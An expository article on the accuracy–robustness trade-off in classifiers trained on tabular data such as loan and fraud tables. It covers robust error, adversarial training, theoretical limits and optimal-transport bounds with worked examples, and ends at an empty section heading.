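# The accuracy–robustness tradeoff in classifiers trained on relational data

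## What clean accuracy and robust accuracy measure on a table

A classifier assigns an input one label from a fixed list. Banks, insurers and network operators train classifiers on database tables to label individual rows, for example to predict from a loan application whether the borrower will repay. People who would gain from a wrong label can alter a row before it is classified, and a classifier that does well on unaltered rows may do badly on altered ones. Making it more robust to such changes often makes it less accurate on unaltered rows. Whether that loss is unavoidable is still disputed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy "inherent" in one part of its guide to attacks on machine learning, but in another part says only that maximising both "may not be possible".

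According to NIST, researchers were using adversarial attacks to fool spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Training methods that reduced the problem also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, and in 2018 and 2019 theorists began to ask why. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, credit a theorem published in 2018 by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues as the first theoretical demonstration of the trade-off. Research on tables came later than research on pictures. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, considered a bank customer who files false information to get a loan. A systematic review by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for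 Tabular Machine Learning*, found 53 studies of attacks on tables. Simonetto (2024), in *TabularBench*, observed that there is even less work on defences.

### A loan table and its attackers

Take a small table of past loans, all at 12 percent interest a year.

| Age | Past defaults | Stated monthly income | Purpose | Loan | Term (months) | Instalment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 3,900 | car | 10,000 | 36 | 332 | repaid |
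| 29 | 2 | 2,100 | old debts | 10,000 | 60 | 222 | not repaid |
| 35 | 0 | 2,800 | repairs | 5,000 | 36 | 166 | repaid |

Each row is a loan, and each column is one of its attributes. The classifier has to predict the last column, the label, from the others. Real versions have more columns. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) builds one from the public records of the lender Lending Club, with 47 input columns and the label "Fully paid" or "Charged Off". It leaves out loans that are still running because their outcomes aren't known yet.

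An applicant can easily change some of these columns by asking for a smaller loan or a longer term, naming a different purpose, or overstating an income that nobody checks. The applicant cannot change age or past defaults, because the bank gets them from other sources. The instalment changes with the loan amount or the term, but the applicant cannot set it separately.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered rows that the classifier labels correctly. An evasion attack alters a row at prediction time so that a trained classifier mislabels it, as the applicant with the invented income does. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the classifier learns to make errors. For example, a dishonest broker could add fictitious repaid loans for garden sheds to the loan table, so that the classifier learns to approve such loans, and then send in real customers who want them. Most research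 on the trade-off concerns evasion, as do the definitions below.

### Robust error

To say how well a classifier stands up to evasion, one must first say what the attacker can do. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, start from the set of rows that an attacker could feasibly produce from a given row $x$. They attach a cost $c(x,x')$ to turning $x$ into $x'$, and they let the attacker spend at most $\varepsilon$. That limit is the budget. It may be a sum of money, but a distance or a number of columns will serve as well. The reach of a row is everything the attacker can turn it into within the budget:

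$$B(x) = \{\, x' \text{ feasible from } x \;:\; c(x,x') \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Leaving a row alone costs nothing, so every row lies in its own reach. The robust error of a classifier $f$ is then the expected worst-case error over each row's reach:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}$ equals 1 when the classifier labels $x'$ as anything other than $y$, the true label of the original row, and 0 otherwise. The maximum equals 1 if any row in the reach gets the wrong label. The expectation averages this maximum over rows drawn from the data distribution. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) define robust error in an equivalent form, for any choice of the sets $B(x)$, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. If the attacker can't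 change any row, each reach contains only the row itself, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Otherwise, robust accuracy is the same or lower.

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, of whom 80 would repay and 20 would not. A classifier gets 73 of the good applicants and 17 of the bad ones right, so its clean accuracy is 90 percent. If only the bad applicants cheat, and 12 of those 17 can afford to falsify their applications in a way that gets them approved, robust accuracy is 78 percent. The robust error of 22 percent consists of 10 points of ordinary error and 12 points from rows that the classifier gets right until they are altered. Zhang and colleagues prove this decomposition for attackers who can move an input only a limited distance.

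A classifier that approves everybody has a clean accuracy of 80 percent and the same robust accuracy, since no lie can change its answer. Judged on robust accuracy alone, it is the better classifier, though no lender would want it. Its predictions are perfectly stable but wrong 20 percent of the time, so stability and robust accuracy need separate names. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) treats accuracy, accuracy on perturbed inputs and constancy of the prediction as three quantities. A reader can learn very little from a robust accuracy of 80 percent without also knowing the clean accuracy and the share of the larger class.

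The formula for robust accuracy uses the worst row within the attacker's reach, but an experiment can only test the rows that its attack finds. If the attack misses a damaging row, the reported robust accuracy is too high.

### Why a table is not an image

Research on images early on adopted a convenient definition of reach as all images within a small distance of the original. Every pixel is the same kind of number, a small change to any of them leaves a valid image, and a person still sees the same cat. None of these properties carries over to tables.

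The columns of a table mix numbers, ordered grades and unordered categories, and Ballet and colleagues note that columns are not interchangeable like pixels. This mix is awkward to handle. In their own experiments, they treated whole-number columns as continuous and dropped the unordered categories.

Tables also have no natural notion of a change too small to notice. Kireev and colleagues imagine a fraud detector that reads the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. There is no good way to decide whether changing the amount from 200 dollars to 201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. Imperceptibility also doesn't matter to a thief who gets 2,000 dollars past the detector. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) keeps the idea but needs seven separate properties to characterise it. The attacker's cost seems a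 better measure for most tables, at least where someone can estimate it.

Then there are the rules that valid rows must satisfy, or integrity constraints. *FraudBench* (2026) describes them as "absent or less explicit" in image classification. In their version of the Lending Club table, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, found 19 columns that an applicant cannot change, 94 bounds on single columns and 10 relations between columns. One relation fixes the instalment $I$ from the loan $L$, the interest rate per period $R$ and the term $T$:

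$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

For a loan of 10,000 at 1 percent a month, the monthly instalment is 332 over 36 months and 222 over 60 months. If an attacker changes the term from 36 to 60 months but leaves the instalment at 332, the row no longer describes a possible loan, and a simple check would reject it. Other tables are even more constrained. A table of network traffic in the same study has 324 fixed columns and 360 relations.

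Attacks designed for images ignore these constraints. Simonetto and colleagues ran the standard one, projected gradient descent, on 4,000 loan applications that the lender should refuse. This attack repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. It fooled a neural network on 22 percent of the applications, but none of the altered rows was valid. An attack that took the constraints into account succeeded on 97 percent, so the first attack greatly understated the network's weakness, whether or not the invalid rows are counted.

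*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) still includes invalid rows. It applies an unconstrained attack to 1,000 rows and counts how often each category of one column changes, and the counts are higher than 1,000 valid rows could produce. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) filters out rows that violate the constraints, so its robust accuracies on tables describe only part of each table and are hard to compare with figures for the whole.

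Finally, robust error is calculated using the original row's label, even after the row is altered. This is safe for an image with a few faint changes, but changing one entry in a table can change the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of "employed" becoming "unemployed", after which a lender would be right to refuse. If an applicant invents an income, the risk is the same as before, so the original label still applies. But an applicant who really does borrow less may have become a better risk, in which case the formula counts a correct approval as an error. Kireev and colleagues don't require the true label to stay the same, because they consider any feasible and affordable change that achieves the attacker's goal a threat. That is reasonable for fraud, but less so for honest applicants who adjust their request.

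### Training against an attacker

The usual defence is adversarial training: training on rows altered by a simulated attacker, with their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem, which in the notation of reach becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

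Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the classifier, and the loss $L$ is a smooth measure of how wrong its answer is. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging row in the reach of $x$. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ so that even this row gets the right label. In practice the two alternate on each batch. If the loss is small on every row in every reach, no permitted attack can succeed, but training uses only the rows that its own attack finds. Training this way may also lower clean accuracy, because a classifier that must give the same answer across the whole reach has to rely less on stated income, which applicants can falsify, even though it is informative about the many who tell the truth.

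### The frontier, and three meanings of "unavoidable"

The frontier is the highest robust accuracy any classifier can have at each level of clean accuracy, for a given data distribution and attacker. On a plot of all possible classifiers, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical axis, it is the upper edge of the points. A classifier below the frontier could improve on one measure without losing on the other. So if a bank retrains its model and clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises, that alone does not prove the trade-off was forced, because both models may lie well below the frontier.

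"Unavoidable" can mean that no classifier is best on both clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example with one numeric column whose values lie between 0 and 1. The label alternates in narrow stripes along that range, and the attacker can move any value by the width of a stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes has a clean accuracy of 100 percent and a robust accuracy of zero. One that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on both, which is the highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach.

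Whether a classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy depends on how the reaches of differently labelled rows overlap. If a good and a bad applicant can both end up submitting the same form, no classifier can be robustly right about both, though it may still label both correctly when neither cheats. If the bad applicant can copy the good applicant's actual form, a classifier can be robustly right about the bad applicant only by refusing the good one, which also lowers clean accuracy.

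Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that this kind of loss occurs for two classes of unequal size with bell-shaped distributions, regardless of training method, computing power or amount of data. When the classes are equal in size, there is no loss because the same classifier is best on both measures. Loan tables tend to have unequal classes because most borrowers repay.

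A loss can also be unavoidable because the training table has too few rows for any learning algorithm to find a good classifier, even though one exists. Schmidt and colleagues describe data for which a single training example is enough, with high probability, to bring clean error down to 1 percent. Yet for an attacker of fixed strength, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of columns before its robust accuracy is much better than a coin toss.

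The weakest meaning is that no known method avoids the loss. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classifiers are in this position. They measured how far apart images of different classes lie in four standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks are usually limited to changes of 0.031. When classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class makes no errors against changes of size up to $r$. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists, and they attribute the loss to training methods that fail to find it. Although they measured only the collected images, not the distribution behind them, and excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy ones, the gap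 is wide.

The classes in a table may not be widely separated, and the degree of separation may well differ from table to table. Two loan applicants can fill in identical forms, and one repays while the other does not. The loan classifiers that Simonetto and colleagues trained ranked a random bad application above a random good one only 72 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for their network-traffic classifiers. The low loan score makes wide separation unlikely, but it does not prove that the classes overlap, since better columns or models might separate them.

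The nine cases that follow fall under these three meanings. Four are theoretical and concern limits that hold for every classifier, or for every learner with a limited sample. The other five are experimental and compare existing methods. An experiment can show that a better method exists, but it can't prove that none exists.

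## One reliable column and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for one made-up data distribution, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. They had images in mind, but their distribution is easier to picture as a table. One column usually matches the label and is hard to change. Each of the other columns predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but together they predict it very accurately, and they are easy to change.

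### A lender with an audited credit file

Suppose a lender has a verdict from an audited credit file for every applicant, plus 900 columns that its app records during the application, such as the time spent on each page or the number of corrected entries. The label $y$ is $+1$ for applicants who would repay and $-1$ for those who would not, and the two groups are equally large. The credit file $x_1$ agrees with the label with probability $p$, say 95 percent. Each of the $d$ behavioural columns follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, whose centre is $+\eta$ for good applicants and $-\eta$ for bad ones:

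$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Once the label is fixed, all the columns are independent of each other.

Let $\eta$ be 0.1. A single behavioural column then predicts the label correctly 54 percent of the time. The average of all 900 columns has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its centre lies three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that ignores the credit file and uses only the sign of this average is right 99.9 percent of the time.

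The attacker can shift every column by up to $2\eta$, here a fifth of a standard deviation. That is too little to turn a $-1$ in the credit file into a $+1$, but enough to move the centre of every behavioural column from 0.1 to $-0.1$, or from $-0.1$ to 0.1. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9 percent of the time.

Other classifiers might combine the columns more cleverly. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers them all: any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

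$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can shift each column by $2\eta$ or more.

### The proof

The proof uses one fixed attack that requires no knowledge of the classifier. The attacker shifts every behavioural column by $2\eta$ towards the wrong label and leaves the credit file unchanged. A good applicant's behavioural columns then have the same distribution as a bad applicant's before the attack, and vice versa.

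Take any classifier. Let $A$ be its error rate on unaltered rows where the credit file is right, and $B$ its error rate on unaltered rows where the file is wrong. Its clean error is

$$pA + (1-p)B \le \delta.$$

After the attack, the row of a good applicant with a favourable file shows the behaviour of a bad applicant. It looks just like the unaltered row of a bad applicant whose file is wrongly favourable. The classifier must therefore answer "good" equally often for both kinds of row, which is correct for the first and an error for the second. The same holds with good and bad exchanged. So the classifier's accuracy on attacked rows with a correct file equals $B$, its clean error rate on rows with a wrong file. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked rows with a wrong file equals $A$, its clean error rate on rows with a correct file.

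Its accuracy under this attack is therefore $pB + (1-p)A$. To compare that with the clean error, multiply the first inequality by $p/(1-p)$:

$$\frac{p^2}{1-p}A + pB \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, $p^2/(1-p)$ is at least $1-p$, so the left side is at least $(1-p)A + pB$. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most $p\delta/(1-p)$. The worst attack within the budget lowers accuracy at least as much as this one, so the same bound holds for robust accuracy.

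The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, how much data it learned from or how much computing power was used to train it.

### What the ceiling allows

With a credit file that is right 95 percent of the time, $p/(1-p)$ is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

Above 95 percent, each further point of clean accuracy lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier that reads only the credit file reaches the ceiling, with clean and robust accuracy both at 95 percent. The lender can get close to the rest of the ceiling by choosing at random between the credit file and the behavioural average for each application. If it uses the credit file for a random fifth of applications and the behavioural average for the rest, its clean accuracy is about 99 percent and its robust accuracy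 about 19 percent. The ceiling is therefore very nearly the frontier for this table.

The training method affects where on the frontier a classifier lands. For weak columns slightly stronger than these, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, clean accuracy above 99 percent and robust accuracy below 1 percent. With adversarial training, both accuracies are $p$. A weak column points to the wrong label on average after the attacker shifts it, so training on attacked rows reduces its weight to zero.

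They found the same pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. As they put weaker pixels back, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. A lender could likewise gain robustness by deleting weakly predictive columns, without changing its learning algorithm. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, though it doesn't prove that the loss of accuracy on those images was unavoidable.

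### How much depends on the assumptions

In the theorem, the attacker can alter the rows of both classes, but a good applicant has no reason to look like a bad one. If only bad applicants alter their rows, the matching argument gives a weaker limit, which is that the share of cheats the classifier catches is at most 19 times the share of good applicants it refuses. Even a classifier with a clean accuracy of 99 percent can therefore catch at most 38 percent of the cheats, and it can reach that limit only if all its errors on unaltered rows are refusals of good applicants.

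Accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. If applicants can shift each behavioural column by only 0.05 instead of 0.2, the plain average is still right 93 percent of the time.

The independence of the columns is the most doubtful assumption for a real table. The proof itself doesn't require the weak columns to be independent of each other. It requires only that the shift turns one class's behaviour into the other's, and that errors in the credit file are unrelated to behaviour. Independence is what makes the weak columns so informative together. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a formula that shows this. For that paper's bell-shaped columns, with equal classes and a linear classifier with weights $w$ and its boundary midway between the classes, the robust error is

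$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon \lVert w\rVert_1 - w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu$ holds the centres of the columns, $\Sigma$ describes their spread and correlation, and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For the average of 900 independent columns without an attack, the fraction is $-3$ and the error is 0.1 percent. If every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.1, the fraction is $-0.31$ and the error is 38 percent. Such a correlation is plausible, since an applicant in a hurry is quick on every page. The ceiling still holds, but the behavioural columns now add almost nothing to the credit file. No classifier gets noticeably above 95 percent, so there is hardly any clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

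Dependence between columns can also make a classifier both accurate and robust. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, describes a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi for tables in which a few hidden factors generate all the columns. If each factor's effect on the columns is much larger than the total shift the attacker can make, the most accurate classifier loses almost no accuracy under attack as the number of columns grows. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites the same result as evidence that such structure can ease the trade-off. The lender's table is far from meeting this condition, because the attacker's total shift is twice the size of the signal.

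Bahmani warns against generalising from hand-picked distributions like these, most of which have a simple, nearly optimal classifier. His more general result is that robustness reduces accuracy when every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply over the range of inputs an attacker can produce.

### Columns that the attacker cannot move

Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, start from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues and freeze $k$ of the weak columns, so that the attacker cannot change them. The average of the frozen columns has the correct sign with probability

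$$p' = \Phi(\eta\sqrt{k}),$$

and no attack can change it. They point out that $p'$ exceeds 99 percent once $k$ reaches $9/\eta^2$. In an example with 200 weak columns, robust accuracy passed 90 percent with far fewer than 200 of them frozen.

For the lender, $9/\eta^2$ is 900, the total number of its behavioural columns. It needs fewer frozen columns than that, because the threshold is higher than necessary and the lender can also use the credit file. A classifier that weights the credit file and the frozen columns optimally, and ignores all the others, has the same clean and robust accuracy. This accuracy is 96.0 percent with 100 frozen columns, 97.6 percent with 200, and 99.2 percent with 400. If only the credit file were frozen, a classifier with 99.2 percent clean accuracy could have a robust accuracy of at most about 15 percent.

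Chandrasekaran and colleagues also restate the theorem with $p'$ in place of $p$, as a limit on any classifier, which is too broad. With 400 frozen columns, $p'$ is 97.7 percent, and their formula would cap robust accuracy at about 35 percent for a clean accuracy of 99.2 percent, but the classifier just described reaches 99.2 percent. Their version holds only for classifiers that ignore the credit file and use the frozen columns only through the sign of their average. Still, they are right about the direction of the effect, which is large.

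However, even a hundred frozen columns would not help the lender if none of them were related to repayment.

### Bell curves and unequal classes

A loss can be forced even without one special column. In the main model of Dobriban and colleagues, all columns follow bell curves with the same spread within each class, and the two classes are centred at $+\mu$ and $-\mu$. The first class contains a fraction $\pi$ of the rows. The attacker can move a row by a total distance of $\varepsilon$, divided among the columns in any way, where $\varepsilon$ is less than the length of $\mu$.

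To find the frontier, they first show that they only need to consider classifiers with flat boundaries. The rows that a classifier gets wrong under attack are those within $\varepsilon$ of its region of errors. Among all regions containing a given share of a bell curve, the region on one side of a flat boundary grows least when its edge moves outwards by $\varepsilon$. So for any classifier, some classifier with a flat boundary has both clean and robust accuracy at least as high.

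The attacker's best move is then straight towards the boundary, which has the same effect as bringing each class centre closer by $\varepsilon$. What remains is ordinary classification with less distance between the classes. On the line through the two centres, the best threshold is

$$t = \frac{\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)}{2\,(\lVert\mu\rVert - \varepsilon)}.$$

If the classes are equally large, the logarithm is zero and the threshold stays at the midpoint for any budget. Otherwise, the threshold moves towards the rarer class as the budget grows, because class frequencies matter more when the evidence is weaker.

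Dobriban and colleagues plot a case in which the rare class makes up 20 percent of the data, each class centre is at a distance of 1 from the midpoint, and the attack budget is 0.5. Suppose the rare class is fraud. The threshold that maximises clean accuracy is 0.69, and the threshold that maximises robust accuracy is 1.39. The attack shifts the threshold as much as changing the ratio of honest to fraudulent rows from 4:1 to 16:1. Their formulas give the following results.

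| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Frauds caught, no attack | Frauds caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 (most accurate) | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% | 42% |
| Threshold 1.39 (most robust) | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% | 19% |
| Threshold 0 (midpoint) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84% | 69% |
| Calls every row honest | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier with the highest robust accuracy catches less than half as many frauds under attack as the most accurate one. Its robust accuracy is higher because it raises fewer false alarms on the large honest class, and robust error is calculated as if honest cases were under attack too. Higher robust accuracy on a fraud table can therefore accompany worse protection against fraud.

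The same problem arises in a similar model, where *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) proves that adversarial training leaves the rare class even less robust than ordinary training does. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) proposes simulating attackers during training and setting a different attack budget for each class, so that both classes end up with the same error rate. In the example above, this puts the threshold at the midpoint. The classifier then catches 69 percent of frauds under attack, but its clean and robust accuracy are both lower. A bank may well prefer the resulting mix of errors, but the method does not move the frontier between clean and robust accuracy.

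If only fraudsters alter their rows, however, only the fraud centre moves, and the best threshold under attack is 0.67, almost the same as without an attack. The trade-off in this example therefore nearly disappears. With equal classes, by contrast, a one-sided attack shifts the best threshold from 0 to $-0.25$ and creates a trade-off where the two-sided attack caused none. The effect of class imbalance thus depends on who attacks, so anyone applying these results to a fraud table needs to establish that first.

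The result for bell curves does not carry over to the lender's table, which has equal classes but a severe trade-off. The main reason is that the lender's attacker has a separate budget for each column. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear classifier against such an attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the strength of every column and drops any column weaker than $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training did the same to the lender's behavioural columns. A trade-off can therefore appear even with equal classes, if some columns are stronger than others. Suppose two columns have centres at 1 and 0.4, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5 for each. The most accurate classifier uses both columns and scores 85.9 percent clean and 66.5 percent robust. The most robust one uses only the first column and scores 84.1 and 69.1 percent.

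Dobriban and colleagues study three classes, with the third midway between the other two, like a lender's grade for doubtful applicants. A narrow middle region is useless under attack because the attacker can push every row out of it. The best classifier of the type they study, which has two parallel boundaries, therefore either makes this region wider than $2\varepsilon$ or never predicts the middle class. A slight change in the class shares can switch the best classifier between these two options.

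### The cost of a little robustness

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, study a single numeric column and measure sensitivity instead of robust accuracy. Sensitivity is the rate at which a classifier's accuracy changes when an attacker shifts the centre or spread of a class. They prove that, under certain conditions, moving the boundaries of the most accurate classifier slightly in the right direction makes it less sensitive. Accuracy is flat at its peak, so a small move lowers it very little.

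In their example, the most accurate classifier is right 78.9 percent of the time and a less sensitive one 77.7 percent. Under each of two manipulations of the data, the less sensitive classifier is still right about 69 percent of the time and beats the first. They call the trade-off fundamental, but they also give a pair of distributions that breaks one of their conditions and shows no trade-off at peak accuracy. Their measure concerns shifts of a whole class, so the theorem does not set an upper limit on robust accuracy.

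Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that when the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is small and the classifier is flexible enough, the boundary of a robust classifier stays close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or of order $\varepsilon$ when the most accurate boundary is regular enough. The lender's table doesn't contradict this result, because the attacker's budget there is small only when measured column by column. A shift of 0.2 in each of 900 columns adds up to a Euclidean distance of 6, which is also the distance between the centres of the two classes in those columns.

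## Calculating the best robust accuracy a table allows

The limits in the previous section hold for assumed distributions, such as bell curves. For a finite list of rows, one can calculate, without assuming a distribution, the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could have on those rows. The calculation uses how common each kind of row is, what its label is, and what an attacker can turn it into.

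### Four kinds of application

Suppose a lender receives only four kinds of application form, and everyone who honestly submits a given kind has the same label.

| Kind | Share of applicants | Label | Can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | bad | B |
| B | 20% | good | – |
| C | 10% | bad | B |
| D | 40% | good | – |

Only bad applicants alter their forms. An A applicant might overstate their income, and a C applicant might name a different purpose. Either change produces the same form that B applicants submit honestly.

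The lender can refuse A and C and approve D without lowering either clean or robust accuracy, so the only decision left is B. If it approves B, it labels every unaltered form correctly, but every bad applicant can get a loan by submitting form B. Clean accuracy is then 100 percent, and robust accuracy is 60 percent, the combined share of B and D. If it refuses B, it turns away the 20 percent of applicants who are honest Bs, but A and C can't get a loan by altering their forms. Clean and robust accuracy are then both 80 percent. Any classifier with 100 percent clean accuracy must approve B, so its robust accuracy is at most 60 percent.

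The lender could also approve form B with probability $q$. As long as applicants can't foresee the random draw, clean accuracy is $80+20q$ percent and robust accuracy is $80-20q$ percent. The frontier is therefore a straight line along which each one-point gain in clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by one point.

The lender's best point on that line depends on how many bad applicants actually cheat. If a share $s$ of them do, approving B classifies $100-40s$ percent of all applicants correctly, and refusing B classifies 80 percent correctly. Approving B is better if fewer than half of the bad applicants cheat.

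The example also shows that verifying incomes is a better use of the lender's money than verifying the purpose. If the lender verifies incomes, A can no longer become B, and approving B gives a clean accuracy of 100 percent and a robust accuracy of 90 percent. Refusing B is then worse on both measures, so the trade-off disappears, although a robust error of 10 percent remains. Verifying the purpose instead stops only C, and approving B then gives a robust accuracy of 70 percent, still below the 80 percent from refusing it.

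### Conflicts and covers

The same reasoning works for any table. Two rows conflict if they have different labels and their reaches share at least one row. No classifier can be robustly right about both. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) represents these conflicts in a conflict graph, which has a point for every row and a line between every two rows that conflict. In the lender's graph, B is connected to A and C, and D has no lines.

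A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line. The rows a classifier gets wrong under attack always form a vertex cover, because no classifier can be right about both ends of a line. A classifier's robust error is therefore at least the weight of the lightest cover, where a row's weight is its share of the table.

Some classifier also achieves this minimum. Take the lightest cover and set its rows aside. No two of the remaining rows conflict, so a classifier can give every row in the reach of a remaining good row the label "good", and every row in the reach of a remaining bad row the label "bad", without ever contradicting itself. What it answers elsewhere doesn't matter. It is right about all the remaining rows whatever the attacker does, so

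$$\min_f R_{\text{rob}}(f) \;=\; \min_{S \text{ covers every conflict}} \;\sum_{i \in S} p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of row $i$. In the lender's graph, B alone is a cover of weight 20 percent, and A and C together are a cover of weight 40 percent. The floor on robust error is 20 percent, and the highest possible robust accuracy is 80 percent.

This formula gives only the most robust end of the frontier, but a small change gives the rest. We can split every kind of row in two, with a share $\lambda$ of honest applicants who alter nothing and a share $1-\lambda$ who alter whatever they can. A classifier's accuracy on this mixed population is $\lambda$ times its clean accuracy plus $1-\lambda$ times its robust accuracy, and the lightest cover of the new graph gives the maximum. As $\lambda$ moves from 0 to 1, this gives the corners of the frontier in order. In the lender's case, the cheating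 As and Cs weigh $40(1-\lambda)$ percent, so they become a lighter cover than B once $\lambda$ passes one half, the same break-even point as before.

### Pairing good rows with bad ones

A table with thousands of rows has too many covers to try them all. With two labels, there is a shortcut, because every line in the graph joins a good row to a bad one. The shortcut is to pair as much good weight as possible with bad weight along the lines, using no weight twice. Each paired portion adds its own weight to the robust error, whichever side the classifier favours, so the total paired weight is a lower limit on that error. The lender can pair all 20 points of B with 20 of the 30 points of A. The cover consisting of B also weighs 20 points. No pairing can outweigh a cover, so this pairing is the heaviest possible and this cover is the lightest.

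The heaviest pairing and the lightest cover always have the same weight when the lines run only between two groups, by a theorem of König and Egerváry. Standard algorithms find the heaviest pairing quickly, even for large graphs. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) used the heaviest pairing to compute a ceiling on robust accuracy that holds for any model, including decision trees and neural networks.

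Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, had put the same idea in a form that also covers continuous distributions. Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, like shifting a heap of sand into a hole of a different shape. Here the heap is the distribution of good rows and the hole is the distribution of bad ones. Moving a good row onto a bad row costs nothing if their reaches meet and 1 if they don't. When the two classes are equally common and $C$ is the lowest total cost, the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues is that

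$$\min_f R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

If an attacker can make the classes indistinguishable, $C$ is 0 and the best classifier is no better than a coin toss. If the attacker can't make any two examples from different classes look the same, $C$ is 1 and the lowest possible robust error is zero.

Suppose the lender had equal numbers of good and bad applicants, with the mix within each group unchanged. B applicants would be a third of the good ones, and moving them onto bad applicants would add nothing to $C$. The other two thirds would be Ds, which meet no bad applicants, so $C$ would be 2/3. The floor would then be 1/6, or 17 percent, which equals B's share of the rebalanced table.

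For two normally distributed classes, Bhagoji and colleagues shift the classes towards each other, as an attacker would, and then pair off whatever overlaps. This pairing implies a minimum error, which a linear classifier attains exactly, so both the pairing and the classifier are optimal. When the classes are equal in size, their solution agrees with the previous section that a trade-off appears only if the attacker's possible shifts differ in shape from the spread of the data, as they do when each column has a separate budget.

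*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport, and on that basis recommends ordinary training on data with altered examples added instead of adversarial training on the original data. The lender could do this with its table, and the number of altered copies it adds would determine its point on the frontier. If it adds one altered copy of each row, good and bad labels have equal weight on form B, so ordinary training favors neither answer. If it adds two, the bad labels outweigh the good ones by 80 to 60, and the learner refuses B.

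### Three labels or more

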